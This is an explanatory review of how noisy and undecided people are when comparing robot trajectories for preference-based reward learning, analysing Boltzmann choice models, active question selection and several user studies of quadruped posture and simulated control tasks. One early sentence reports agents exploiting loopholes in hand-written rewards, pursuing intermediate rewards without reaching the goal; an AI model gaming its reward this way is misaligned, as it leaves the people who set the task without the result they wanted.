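# How noisy people are when they compare robot trajectories: evidence from user studies

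## How robots learn from comparisons, and what counts as a wrong answer

Preference-based reward learning teaches a robot what a person wants by asking the person to compare trajectories. A trajectory is a sequence of the robot's states and actions, such as an arm's whole reach for a plate. The person watches two trajectories, usually on video, and picks the better one. A learning program uses many such answers to estimate the person's reward function, a rule that scores how good each trajectory is. The robot then trains to behave in ways that score highly.

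Roboticists began using comparisons because hand-written reward functions and demonstrations are both hard to get right. Reward functions tend to have loopholes. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that pursued intermediate rewards and never achieved the actual goal. Demonstrations need someone who can operate the robot well, and few people can, because remote control is difficult and robots have many joints (Bıyık, 2022, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*). Choosing between two videos is much easier, but a single choice carries at most one bit of information, so each answer matters, and some are wrong. People make mistakes, contradict themselves or say they cannot decide, especially when the two options are almost equally good.

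### From an answer to a reward function

The simplest reward function is a weighted sum of measurable features of a trajectory, such as the robot's speed and its distance from obstacles. An engineer picks the features, and the program learns the weights, which represent how much the person cares about each feature. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) uses the form R(ξ) = ω·Φ(ξ), where ξ is a trajectory, Φ(ξ) is its list of features and ω is the list of weights. The program starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and updates it by Bayes' rule after every answer. The new probability of a given ω is proportional to its old probability times the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024) still uses this linear form.

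The other common design replaces the weighted sum with a neural network, so nobody has to pick the features. People usually compare segments, which are short clips of a trajectory. In *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024), a segment was 50 time steps, or 1.5 seconds of video. The network gives each state-action pair a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a segment is the segment's return. Training adjusts the network until the segments that people chose tend to have the higher returns. The robot practises against the current version of the reward, and some of the new trajectories it produces become the next questions. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses an offline variant, in which all the questions come from a fixed store of recorded behaviour.

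Both designs depend on the same ingredient, the probability that a person with a given reward function gives a given answer.

### The Boltzmann choice model

Most of this work takes that probability from the Boltzmann model, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two options. The chance that a person picks A over B is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) − R(B) is the reward gap, and β is the rationality coefficient, which sets how sharply the chance of choosing the better option rises with the gap. The formula follows exactly if the person perceives each option's reward with random error, picks whichever looks larger, and the errors follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution.

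An example from Bıyık and colleagues makes the numbers concrete. A household robot wants to know how fast it should reach for a plate, somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second. Suppose the person's ideal is 8, and the reward drops by one point for every metre per second away from it. Then 5.1 beats 4.9 by a gap of 0.2, and 6 beats 4 by a gap of 2. The model gives these chances of a correct answer:

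| Reward gap | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.2 (4.9 or 5.1 m/s) | 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 99% |
| 2 (4 or 6 m/s) | 50% | 88% | over 99.9% |

At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the chance of an error falls to zero. The table shows 73% twice because the predictions depend only on the product of β and the reward gap. Multiplying every reward by five and dividing β by five leaves every prediction unchanged. A value of β therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing the units of the reward. This matters because many papers leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1 without discussion, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) notes.

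The assumed β also determines how much a mistaken answer misleads the program. Suppose the program considers it equally likely that the person wants 8 metres per second or 2, and asks them to choose between 4 and 6. The person wants 8 but mistakenly chooses 4. A program that assumes β = 1 lowers the probability of 8 from 50% to 12%. A program that assumes β = 5 lowers it to about 0.005% and will need many more answers to recover. Ghosal and colleagues prove that, in general, the likelihood of the true reward after a suboptimal choice falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

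Kaufmann and colleagues observe that a perfectly reliable person's choices show only which option is better, whereas the frequency of a noisy person's mistakes shows by how much. This works only if the mistakes follow the model, which is quite restrictive. It assumes that the better option is the more likely choice whenever there is a gap in return between the two, and that errors depend only on the size of that gap. It leaves out tiredness, the order of the questions, and the tendency to judge a video by how it begins and ends, all of which Kaufmann and colleagues list as known influences on human choices. The basic formula also doesn't allow a person to decline to choose. Bıyık and colleagues add an "about equal" answer by including an indifference threshold, δ. The formula also assumes that people judge by return, but they may judge by regret, which is roughly how far the behaviour falls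 short of the best available.

### Two kinds of near tie

Speeds of 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second are hard to compare because nobody can see the difference. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, had the same problem with robot arms, where two segments could differ only slightly in joint position.

Someone whose ideal speed is 5 can easily tell 4 from 6 but has no reason to prefer either, since both miss by the same amount. In *DAPPER*, Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) build their method around this case, in which the trajectories look different but neither is clearly preferable. In their test material, the target body height for a four-legged robot was 45 centimetres, and the candidates included robots standing at 37 and 53. With equal tilt, those two are exactly tied, although one stands 16 centimetres taller.

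A comparison is a near tie when the reward gap between the two trajectories is small. The trajectories may look alike, or the person may see the difference and like both equally. A slower replay or a closer camera might help when they look alike. Better video won't help someone who likes both equally, and in that case neither answer is much of a mistake.

Much of the literature does not distinguish between options that are equally good and options that are hard to compare. In *CLARIFY*, Mu and colleagues define an ambiguous question as one whose segments are too similar to compare, but their method is meant to group trajectories by similar performance, which is a different property. The "can't decide" answer in the study by Kadokawa and colleagues also covers both options that are equally good and options that are difficult to rank.

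People can also choose the wrong trajectory when the reward gap is large, if the gap comes from a detail they don't notice. Under the Boltzmann model, such errors are very unlikely. *FARPLS* (2024), which describes a labelling interface for robot videos, reports from a formative study with 12 people that viewers may overlook features that do not stand out and settle on biased criteria as a result.

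### What makes an answer wrong

A study needs a standard for correct answers before it can report an error rate. User studies of robot comparisons have used three: a target the experimenter imposes, the reward function built into the simulator, and a reward function fitted to the person's own answers.

Kadokawa and colleagues showed five participants a reference video of the robot in the desired posture and asked which of two other videos came closer to it. This was meant to keep individual taste out of the measurement, and it largely does, because the gap is known for every pair and a wrong answer is usually a failure to see or to judge. Ghosal and colleagues did something similar with seven users in a grid world, giving each of them several reward functions to answer by. A limitation of both designs is that people judge by somebody else's goal, and Ghosal and colleagues concede that they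 assume one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. Neither study shows how consistently the same person would apply a preference of their own.

Even here, an answer marked wrong can reflect taste. Participants in the study by Kadokawa and colleagues had to consider both body height and tilt but could prioritise either, while the answer key weighted the two equally after scaling each by its range. If one robot stands level but 8 centimetres too low, and another is at the right height but tilted by 8 degrees, the level one is correct according to the key. A participant who cares more about height would pick the other, and the study would count that answer as wrong.

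The simulator's built-in reward is the most convenient standard for judging people's answers. Standard benchmark tasks come with a reward function written by their designers, so a researcher can compute the return of any segment and measure how often people agree with it, which is called the match rate. This takes no extra work and ties people's answers to the scale on which most methods are tested, but it can't separate a mistake from a difference of opinion. *S-EPOA* reduces this problem with written instructions. For the walking quadruped, labellers were to look first at whether it stood upright, then at its speed, then at how high its centre was off the ground. The labellers were also the paper's authors, who knew the tasks. A mismatch under those conditions is more likely to be a real mistake, but the result is weak evidence about people who don't know the tasks and bring their own idea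 of good walking.

*Residual Reward Models* (2025), which used five volunteers, shows how far people's judgements can diverge from the simulator's scores. The interface displayed each segment's return above the animation, as a reference for ambiguous pairs. In comparisons of the kind the paper illustrates, most labellers still preferred the segment with the lower return, because a high-scoring segment can look clumsy or indirect. A match rate would count those choices as errors. The display could also raise the match rate, since users were meant to fall back on the return when they did not know which segment was better. Agreement on near ties would then partly measure whether they had read the number.

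People also differ from one another, so no single built-in reward can suit them all. In *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference* (2023), the scores of five labellers mostly agreed. Each labeller saw a different random sample of pairs, which may explain some of the disagreement.

To avoid imposing anyone else's taste, a researcher can estimate a reward function from some of a person's answers and check it against others. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020) measure accuracy on held-out comparisons this way in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, though with simulated rewards. Bıyık and colleagues instead asked participants to judge trajectories optimised for the rewards that the program had learned from them. Such checks show whether a person's answers are consistent with one another and whether the program has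 learned something the person recognises.

An answer that disagrees with the fitted reward is not necessarily a mistake. If someone cares about smoothness and the features don't include it, their answers will look noisy even if they are perfectly consistent. Earlier mistakes may also have distorted the fitted reward, so that a correct answer counts as wrong. People may not even have a fixed preference to recover. Kaufmann and colleagues cite psychological research in which people construct their preferences while answering. Bıyık and colleagues had participants rank the features before the session to encourage consistency, which is sensible, but it means that part of the consistency came from the procedure.

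Some studies, such as *FARPLS*, measure consistency directly, without an answer key, so they need no reward function. A person who overlooks the same detail in every video will also be very consistent, so this measure can miss errors.

### Why robots end up asking about near ties

Most systems choose which questions to ask, a practice known as active learning, and several popular ways of choosing favor near ties. If robots drew their questions at random, near ties might be only a minor problem.

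The robot in the earlier example knows only that the ideal speed lies between 0 and 10. The most efficient question splits that range in half, so that a correct answer rules out every speed on one side of 5. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 does this, and so does comparing 4 with 6, but a person who wants 8 answers the first question correctly 55% of the time and the second 88% of the time. A program that scores questions only by what a correct answer would rule out gives both the same score. Bıyık and colleagues prove that under volume removal, a popular criterion of this type, the best possible question shows the same trajectory twice. They argue that the method works in practice only because the search gets stuck on other, more useful questions before it finds that one.

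A prediction of 50% can mean two things. Every plausible reward function may make the pair a tie, or half of them may favour A with near certainty while the other half favour B. Bıyık and colleagues separate the cases by information gain, which is the program's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty the person would have when giving it. For the tie, both uncertainties are one bit, so the gain is zero and the question is useless. For the split, the gain is nearly one bit because the person would have almost no uncertainty.

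Systems with neural networks often train several reward networks and ask about the pairs on which they disagree most. *S-EPOA* shows that this also favours pairs with small reward gaps, because the Boltzmann curve is steepest at zero. If the networks' estimates scatter by one point either way around the true gap, their predictions run from 27% to 73% when that gap is 0, but only from 95% to 99% when it is 4. The proof assumes that a network's errors on the two segments are independent, which is doubtful for nearly identical segments, so it better fits ties between segments that look different. Ties between nearly identical segments also occur in practice. Hejna and Sadigh found that questions chosen by disagreement often showed segments that looked identical to people, so they let users skip questions and mixed in more random ones.

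The number of near ties in a study depends heavily on how the researchers picked the pairs. Two groups of labellers who both err on 20% of questions may differ greatly in skill if one group compared random pairs and the other compared pairs chosen for disagreement. Their error rates can be compared only if the studies break them down by reward gap.

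## How often people could not decide: a study of quadruped posture

The human experiment in *DAPPER* gives such a breakdown. Kadokawa and colleagues (*IEEE Robotics & Automation Magazine*, April 2026) asked five participants the same 105 questions about ANYmal, a four-legged robot, walking in simulation. Each question showed two candidate videos below a reference video of the target posture, with the body level and 45 centimetres off the ground. Participants answered "Left is better", "Right is better" or "Can't decide". Each participant saw the questions in a different random order. An answer took about 7 seconds on average, so the full set took roughly 12 minutes.

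The candidates came from 25 versions of the robot, one for each combination of five body heights (29, 37, 45, 53 and 61 centimetres) and five tilts (−8, −4, 0, 4 and 8 degrees). The researchers trained each version separately until it held its posture. They also penalised any version that strayed from a forward speed of 1 metre per second or hit something with its body or legs, which kept other obvious differences out of the videos.

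### Measuring the gap

Height and tilt have different units, so the researchers divide each error by the feature's full range, which is 40 centimetres for height (25 to 65) and 20 degrees for tilt (−10 to 10). They add the two results and divide by the square root of the number of features, here √2:

error = (|height − 45| / 40 + |tilt| / 20) / √2

The gap between two candidates is the absolute difference between their errors. A smaller error is better, so the reward is the negative of the error and the gap is a reward gap.

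A robot at 45 centimetres with a tilt of 4 degrees has no height error and a tilt error of 4/20 = 0.2, for a combined error of 0.2/√2 = 0.14. A robot at 53 centimetres with the same tilt also has a height error of 8/40 = 0.2, for a combined error of 0.4/√2 = 0.28. The robot at 45 centimetres is the correct answer because its combined error is lower by 0.14. On this scale, 8 centimetres of height error count as much as 4 degrees of tilt.

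### What the participants answered

At the smallest gaps, participants answered "can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as the gap grew, and at gaps above 0.4 all five participants chose a robot every time. When they chose, they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap and always right above 0.3. Below 0.4, participants differed in how often they could decide, which Kadokawa and colleagues attributed to individual ability.

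The accuracy figure covers only the questions participants felt able to answer. Suppose that at the smallest gaps they made a choice on 40% of questions and got 80% of those right. Then 32% of all their responses were right, 8% were wrong and 60% were "can't decide". If they had been forced to choose every time, and had guessed at random when undecided, they would have scored about 62%. They would have looked far less reliable with the same judgement.

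Some of the pairs must have been exact ties or very close to it. A choice between exact ties is neither right nor wrong, so the 80% accuracy at the smallest gaps must come from pairs with at least a slight difference and can't describe accuracy at a gap of zero.

### What the imposed target removes

The shared target let the researchers count errors, but it also removed much of the difficulty of stating real preferences. Participants did not have to work out what they liked or remember it from one question to the next, because the target stayed on the screen. The researchers also told them to ignore the gait and judge only height and tilt. Someone choosing a walking style for their own robot would have none of this help and would probably be undecided more often.

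Participants could still weight height and tilt differently from the answer key, and how much this matters depends on the pairs. If every robot held its listed posture exactly, the 25 versions would form 300 possible pairs with only five different gaps:

| Gap | Possible pairs | Pairs where one robot is closer in height and the other in tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 40 |
| 0.14 | 132 | 24 |
| 0.28 | 72 | 0 |
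| 0.42 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.57 | 4 | 0 |

The researchers picked their 105 questions from such pairs to cover a range of gaps. At gaps of 0.28 and above, the better robot is at least as close to the target on both features, so no way of weighting them could reverse the answer, and participants who chose the other robot were mistaken. At 0.14, some answers marked wrong could be differences in taste. Under the answer key, a robot at the right height with a tilt of 4 degrees beats a level robot that stands 16 centimetres too tall, but a participant who cared more than twice as much about tilt would reasonably pick the level one.

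In the table, whenever the gap is above 0.4, the better robot is closer to the target in both height and tilt, so participants never had to trade one against the other. This may matter at least as much as the size of the gap in explaining why they always decided. If one robot were much better overall but worse in one respect, people might hesitate even at gaps this large.

The exact cut-offs are also uncertain. No pair listed in the table has a gap between 0.28 and 0.42, so cut-offs at 0.3 and 0.4 would separate the same pairs. The trained robots presumably missed their listed postures by a little, which would scatter the gaps, but few questions can have fallen between the two cut-offs. The reported changes, with accuracy becoming perfect at 0.3 and indecision vanishing at 0.4, are better read as a single change somewhere between 0.28 and 0.42.

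Every pair in the table differs by at least 8 centimetres in height or 4 degrees in tilt. So when people could not decide, the two robots usually looked different but seemed about equally far from the target, although a 4-degree difference may be hard to see in a small video. The experiment provides little evidence about pairs that look identical.

### What five people can establish

Five participants can be enough when a study needs many answers from each person more than it needs many people. Smith and Little (2018) defend such experiments, which are common in vision research, in *Small is beautiful*. If each participant answers enough questions to show a relationship on their own, five participants amount to five repetitions of the experiment. The argument is strongest when the researcher can measure the stimulus precisely and control the conditions tightly. Kadokawa and colleagues did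 both, measuring postures in centimetres and degrees and keeping the target fixed.

The study is limited by how few answers it has from each person. Spread over the range of gaps, 105 questions leave perhaps 20 per participant at a given gap. If someone answers "can't decide" to 12 out of 20, their true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, at 95% confidence. The data are enough to show that indecision falls as the gap grows, but not to draw an accurate curve for one person.

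Averaging the five curves can also hide how individuals behaved. Smith and Little recall a classic case from research on learning in which each individual grasps the task suddenly but at a different moment, so the group average rises smoothly, as though everyone had learned gradually. Similarly, if each participant had a sharp cut-off, never choosing below it and always choosing above it, averaging curves with five different cut-offs would produce a gradual slope. The published results are means and standard deviations across participants, which makes it hard to tell whether individuals changed gradually or abruptly.

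*Bayesian inference of population prevalence* (Ince, Paton and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the number of participants who showed an effect to estimate what share of a population would show it. Suppose that a statistical test with a 5% false-positive rate, run separately on each participant, found that all five were undecided more often at small gaps than at large ones. If every share is assumed to be equally likely beforehand, the method gives a 95% probability that at least 59% of the population would pass the same test. This supports the claim that the pattern is common, but the 60% figure and the gap at which indecision disappears remain very uncertain for anyone outside the study. The estimate also applies only to the population from which the five participants came.

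### From the answers to a scripted teacher

Kadokawa and colleagues used the experiment to help design a scripted teacher, because testing a learning method takes thousands of answers, more than they could reasonably collect by hand. The scripted teacher computes the gap for each pair. If the gap exceeds a threshold, it picks the robot with the smaller error, and otherwise it answers "can't decide". Using the human results as a guide, the researchers set three thresholds: 0.2 ("Small"), 0.3 ("Medium") and 0.4 ("Large"). With a higher threshold, the teacher answers "can't decide" more often.

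These teachers' thresholds look rather large in centimetres. When two robots have the same tilt, the 0.2 teacher chooses only if one is at least 11 centimetres closer to the target height, and the 0.3 teacher needs 17. The 0.4 teacher would need 23 centimetres, but no height in the range is more than 20 centimetres off target, so it can never choose on height alone. It can never choose on tilt alone either. It answers "can't decide" when one robot is in the perfect posture and the other is at the same height but tilted by 10 degrees, a gap of 0.35. Participants who chose at gaps that large were always right, so it seems unlikely that many of them would have been unable to decide on such a pair.

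A hard threshold also removes the gradual part of human indecision. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2017), in *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks*, describe a more realistic alternative. A person perceives each option with some random error and compares the two. If the perceived difference is too small for that person's liking, they are undecided, and otherwise they pick the option that seems better. When the person treats both options alike, the chance of being undecided is

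P(undecided) = Φ((δ − m)/σ) − Φ((−δ − m)/σ)

where m is the true difference, σ is the typical size of the perceptual error in the comparison, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and δ is the smallest perceived difference on which the person will act. It does the same job as the indifference threshold in models of robot comparisons.

The table below applies the formula to two imaginary people with equally good eyesight. The cautious one has a δ of 0.84σ, chosen so that they cannot decide 60% of the time when there is a true tie, and the bolder one has a δ of 0.25σ.

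| True difference | Cautious: can't decide | Cautious: wrong | Bolder: can't decide | Bolder: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 20% | – |
| 1σ | 40% | 3% | 12% | 11% |
| 2σ | 12% | 0.2% | 3% | 1% |

People who are willing to choose when less sure answer more questions and make more mistakes, so the share of "can't decide" answers reflects both how well people can tell the options apart and how sure they want to be before choosing. Participants in the posture study who were undecided more often may have been less able to tell the postures apart, as Kadokawa and colleagues suggest, or just more careful. Different instructions, such as a request to use "can't decide" sparingly, could have changed the overall share of these answers without changing how well anyone could tell the postures apart.

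The scripted teacher leaves too many close comparisons undecided and makes too few mistakes to match the participants. It never chooses when the gap is below its threshold, but participants chose on about 40% of questions even at the smallest gaps and were mostly right. They also sometimes picked the wrong robot at gaps between 0.2 and 0.3, while the teacher never errs above its threshold. Its missing answers make learning look harder than it would be with people, but its lack of errors has the opposite effect. Other scripted teachers do include errors, but Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that theirs does not capture the wrong answers people give to hard pairs.

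The researchers have some evidence that the method can work even when some answers are wrong. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the pairs from three still frames per video. It tended to be overconfident and rarely chose "can't decide" on its own, so the researchers had it run a statistical test on its estimates and answer "can't decide" when it found no significant difference. Under *DAPPER*, it left 24% of questions undecided and got 85% of the others right, and the robot still learned the target posture. GPT-5's errors may differ from human ones, so this is only indirect evidence about people.

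### How the threshold changed the number of questions

*DAPPER* is designed to show people pairs of trajectories that they can decide between. After each update of the reward, it trains a new version of the robot from scratch and pairs its trajectories with those of earlier versions. These pairs are more varied than pairs from a single version that changes slowly. A separate network learns from the "can't decide" answers which pairs a person could decide between, and the robot earns extra reward for behaviour that would be easy to tell apart from earlier behaviour. The network that estimates the person's preferences learns only from the pairs where the person chose one trajectory.

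The researchers counted how many questions it took for the robot's posture error to fall below 0.02, with a limit of 2,000 questions and five runs per setting. Higher thresholds required more questions. At the "Large" threshold, *DAPPER* needed the fewest, and the same method without the extra reward needed over three times as many. The standard approach, which compares trajectories from a single version of the robot, never reached the target within the limit. Kadokawa and colleagues estimate that their method needs about a tenth as many questions as earlier approaches, though it still needs hundreds.

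The researchers also tested thresholds outside the range they had seen in people. At zero, where the teacher answers every question, *DAPPER* kept a smaller advantage over the standard approach, because a single slowly changing robot offers too little variety to learn from quickly. *DAPPER*'s benefit therefore does not come entirely from avoiding indecision. At very high thresholds, pairs with a large enough gap became so rare that *DAPPER* failed too.

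That failure could matter for more realistic tasks. The researchers reused the 0.3 threshold for tasks with four and six features, including the timing of the robot's steps, but the participants had judged only two features. The measure divides by the square root of the number of features, so the total difference in errors needed to reach the threshold rises from 0.42 with two features to 0.73 with six, where each error is a share of its feature's range. Kadokawa and colleagues also expect people to be undecided over a wider range of gaps when they have more features to consider, but they have not measured how much wider.

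## How often forced choices matched the simulator's reward

The posture study let people answer that they couldn't decide. Without that option, an undecided person has to guess, so the match rate should fall towards 50% as the gap narrows. In *S-EPOA*, Mu and colleagues tested for this in four tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated robots with built-in reward functions. A two-legged "cheetah" and a two-legged walker had to run, and a four-legged robot had to walk in one task and run in another.

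Mu and colleagues showed labellers two clips of 50 steps, or 1.5 seconds, and asked them to choose the one that better met written instructions. They used pairs whose returns differed by 500, 100 or 10, and collected 60 labels for each difference. Labels matched the simulator's reward less often as the difference shrank. They published the match rates as a bar chart without printed values, so the trend is clearer than the exact percentages for each task.

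The instructions ranked the criteria. For the running walker, labellers first checked whether each walker stood upright, then which moved faster, and then which travelled further. For the cheetah, they compared speed and used distance to break ties. Distance can break few ties, because in two clips of equal length the faster cheetah also travels further.

The instructions put posture before speed, but the simulator combines the two into one number, so a slow walker that is barely upright could win under the instructions and still have a lower return than a fast one that leans too far. Some mismatches may therefore come from labellers who followed the instructions correctly.

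### What a gap of 500 means

The differences in reward are too large to be between the clips themselves. The reward in these tasks is at most one point per step, so a 50-step clip can total at most 50. A full episode lasts 1,000 steps and can total 1,000, so a gap of 500 is probably between the two episodes the clips came from. The paper doesn't state this, but its scripted teacher also compares whole trajectories, answering at random when their returns are close.

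If that is right, two cheetah trajectories with a reward gap of 500 differ by about 5 metres per second in average speed, since the cheetah's reward rises in proportion to speed up to 10 metres per second. A gap of 100 corresponds to about 1 metre per second, and a gap of 10 to only about 0.1.

It would also mean that the labellers saw only a twentieth of each episode, while their answers were scored against the reward for the whole episode. A robot can run well for 1.5 seconds and fall over later. At a gap of 10, the slightly worse episode could easily have the better clip, and a labeller who chose that clip would be marked wrong. The low match rates at small gaps would then reflect unrepresentative clips as well as human error.

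The later experiment in *CLARIFY* doesn't seem to have this problem. Mu and colleagues tested a walking version of the two-legged walker and two robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, another standard benchmark: turning a dial, and driving in a nail with a hammer. Clips again lasted 50 steps, and here the gaps fit within what a clip can earn:

| Task | Highest possible return | Large gap | Medium gap | Small gap |
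|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S-EPOA*, all four tasks (if per episode) | 1,000 | 500 (50%) | 100 (10%) | 10 (1%) |
| *CLARIFY*, dial and hammer (per clip) | 500 | 300 (60%) | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
| *CLARIFY*, walker (per clip) | 50 | 30 (60%) | 10 (20%) | 1 (2%) |

Labellers in this experiment could skip unclear questions, so the choice was not strictly forced. Mu and colleagues measured the share of questions that were answered, which they call clarity, and the share of those answers that agreed with the simulator. Both rose with the gap. Skipping evidently did not remove all the hard cases, because the answers people did give were still less accurate at small gaps. The indecision model predicts the same pattern for anyone who acts on a noisy impression.

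*CLARIFY* tested only three differences in return per task, which is too few to draw a curve. None of them was between 2% and 20% of the highest possible return, so labellers could have begun to struggle anywhere in that range.

The results rule out a Boltzmann model with β = 1 and rewards in the simulator's own units. Under that model, a person would make a mistake about once in 22,000 answers when the rewards differ by 10. The labellers made mistakes at that gap within a few dozen answers, so β must be well below 1 on this scale.

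### How much 60 labels by the authors can show

If the true match rate is 50%, the rate measured from 60 labels will fall between about 37% and 63% in 95% of samples, a margin of 13 percentage points. If the true rate is 90%, the margin is about 8 points. The difference between two bars is more uncertain than either bar alone, so a drop from 75% to 60% on one task could easily be chance. The trend is better supported than any single bar because it appears across several tasks.

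These margins assume 60 labels per task. The appendix to *S-EPOA* reports 60 "for each reward difference", which could also mean 60 shared among the four tasks. Each bar would then come from 15 labels and have a margin of 25 points. *CLARIFY* reports 20 questions per reward difference across three random seeds (repetitions with different random starting values), which makes 60 questions if each seed had its own 20. If labellers skipped half of them, the accuracy figure would come from 30 answers and have a margin of 18 points.

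*CLARIFY* and *S-EPOA* both used their own authors as labellers, and neither paper breaks the results down by person or reports how often two labellers agreed. The instructions in *CLARIFY* also named the parts of the simulator's reward. For the dial, labellers were told to compare how accurately the arm reached it (the "reach component"), then how well the gripper had closed, then how near the arm was to its target position. Knowing what the simulator rewards should raise the match rate, so these experiments probably understate how often newcomers would disagree with the simulator.

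Mu and colleagues also knew what they expected to find, and they don't describe hiding the size of the gap from the labellers. Someone who believes that a pair is a toss-up may look at it less carefully, which would exaggerate the fall in accuracy at small gaps. A skip option leaves more room for this effect, since the labeller decides when a pair is too unclear to judge. Expertise would raise measured accuracy at every gap size, while expectation would make it fall more steeply as the gap shrinks.

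### Why disagreement favours similar returns

Errors at small gaps matter more if the learning program keeps choosing questions with small gaps, which it tends to do when it selects them by disagreement. *S-EPOA* proves this tendency in Proposition 1 under several assumptions.

Mu and colleagues start with a group of reward networks that each estimate a segment's return. Each estimate equals the true return plus a normally distributed error, whose typical size, c, is the same for all networks and segments. If the true returns of two segments differ by Δ, a network's estimate of the gap is centred on Δ, with a typical error of √2 × c. The Boltzmann formula turns each estimated gap into a predicted probability that the first segment wins. Disagreement is the variance of these predictions across the networks.

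That variance has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

variance ≈ μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/t)) and t = √(1 + πc²/4)

Here μ is the average prediction. The gap between the true returns affects the variance only through μ(1 − μ), which is largest when the returns are equal and μ is one half. With c = 1, the variance is 0.063 for an exact tie, 0.038 for a gap of 2 and 0.011 for a gap of 4, so a program that selects for the highest variance will pick the tie.

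The argument depends mostly on the assumption that c is constant, which is often false. The predictions of networks trained on a few hundred comparisons tend to vary more for behaviour they have rarely seen. If the gap is 4 and the networks' errors on these two segments are also around 4, the formula gives 0.137, more than twice the value for the tie. In that case, using disagreement leads the program to pick a question that is both easy for a person and informative, which is why people use the method.

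The proof also requires each network's predictions to be right on average. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions will match and the program won't select the pairs that would reveal it. The assumption of independent errors fails when two clips are nearly identical. A network's errors on the two clips then largely cancel, leaving little disagreement among the networks. Finally, Mu and colleagues used only three networks in their experiments. A variance computed from three numbers is a rough estimate, and the highest of many such estimates will often be high by chance.

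Even where the assumptions hold, the proof covers only similar returns, not the similar-looking behaviour that Mu and colleagues infer from it.

A test in *CLARIFY* gives better support for the practical claim. Mu and colleagues counted how many of each method's questions had a gap in return large enough for a scripted teacher to answer, with the cut-off at half the average return of a clip. One baseline, OPRL, picks the pairs with the most disagreement. The other two, a plain reward network and the Preference Transformer, are not built around disagreement.

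| Method | Dial | Hammer | Sweeping an object into place | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRL | 32% | 13% | 26% | 16% |
| Plain reward network | 47% | 50% | 37% | 36% |
| Preference Transformer | 44% | 49% | 32% | 38% |
| *CLARIFY* | 76% | 63% | 69% | 47% |

OPRL had the lowest share on every task, and on the hammer task its share was about a quarter of the other baselines'. So the tendency the proposition describes appears in practice, whether or not its assumptions hold exactly.

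*CLARIFY* first learns a map of the clips from earlier answers, placing two clips far apart if people could choose between them and close together if people skipped the pair. It then filters the candidate pairs to favour distances at which people usually gave an answer, and then picks the remaining pairs with the most disagreement.

### What labellers made of the selected questions

Both methods also did better with human labellers. *S-EPOA* teaches the robot a range of distinct behaviours before asking any questions. It then selects questions using a score that is higher when there is more disagreement and a larger predicted difference in return between the two behaviours. Mu and colleagues compared it with PEBBLE, SURF and RUNE, all run with disagreement-based selection, and collected 20 labels in each of three runs per method. Labellers matched the simulator more often on the questions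 from *S-EPOA*. In a similar test in *CLARIFY*, on the dial, hammer and walker tasks, labellers answered more of its questions than of OPRL's and agreed with the simulator more often on those they answered.

The most informative figures come from a longer test on the walker, in which Mu and colleagues collected 100 responses in each of three runs per method and trained the robot on the result:

| | *CLARIFY* | OPRL |
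|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 63% (± 9) | 53% (± 6) |
| Answers that matched the simulator | 87% (± 9) | 67% (± 5) |
| Return of the trained robot | 421 (± 52) | 266 (± 34) |

The ranges are standard deviations across the three runs. Out of every 100 questions, OPRL received about 36 answers that matched and 18 that didn't, while *CLARIFY* received roughly 55 and 8.

In the OPRL study, labellers who knew the task and were free to skip questions still disagreed with the simulator on a third of those they answered. Participants did much better in the posture study, where they were right more than 80% of the time at every gap. This may be partly because the posture study kept a target on the screen, whereas the walker's return depends on a formula that combines standing, posture and speed.

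The match rates of the two methods differ by 20 points on the same task and with the same pool of labellers. Some of the difference could still be luck, since each method had only three runs. The labellers' expectations could also explain some of it, because the labellers were again the authors, and Mu and colleagues don't describe hiding which method had produced a question.

### Clips from different stages of a task

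To open a window, a robot arm must first grasp the handle and then pull it. Luan, Mu and colleagues (2025) argue in *STAIR* that people also struggle to compare a clip of the first stage with one of the second, because the two show different jobs. They draw on event segmentation theory, the idea in psychology that people divide what they watch into separate events, and suggest that comparing across events takes more mental effort.

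Luan and colleagues' first experiment used clips of 20 steps, about one second, from robots that had already learned to open a door, a drawer or a window. The researchers paired the clips at random and collected 20 answers per task. The labellers, again the authors, could pick either clip or call them indistinguishable. They tended to prefer clips that started later, when the task was closer to completion. The researchers plot the answers by starting time but don't give an overall rate for "indistinguishable".

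This result does not fit well with the idea that such comparisons are ambiguous, since labellers who reliably pick the later clip find the choice fairly easy. But their answers are of little use to the robot, because the program learns from them that pulling the handle is better than reaching for it, but not how to do either one well. Luan and colleagues work out the extreme case, in which the stage alone decides every comparison between stages. In a task with ten equally common stages, only about one random question in ten would compare two actions within the same stage.

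Someone who simply prefers the later clip will usually agree with the simulator, because Meta-World's reward functions generally give more reward as the arm gets closer to finishing. In the dial and hammer tasks, many of the pairs with a gap of 300 probably compare a clip from early in the task with one in which the arm had nearly finished. High accuracy on those pairs would show that people can recognise progress, but would give little evidence of whether they can tell a good grasp from a poor one.

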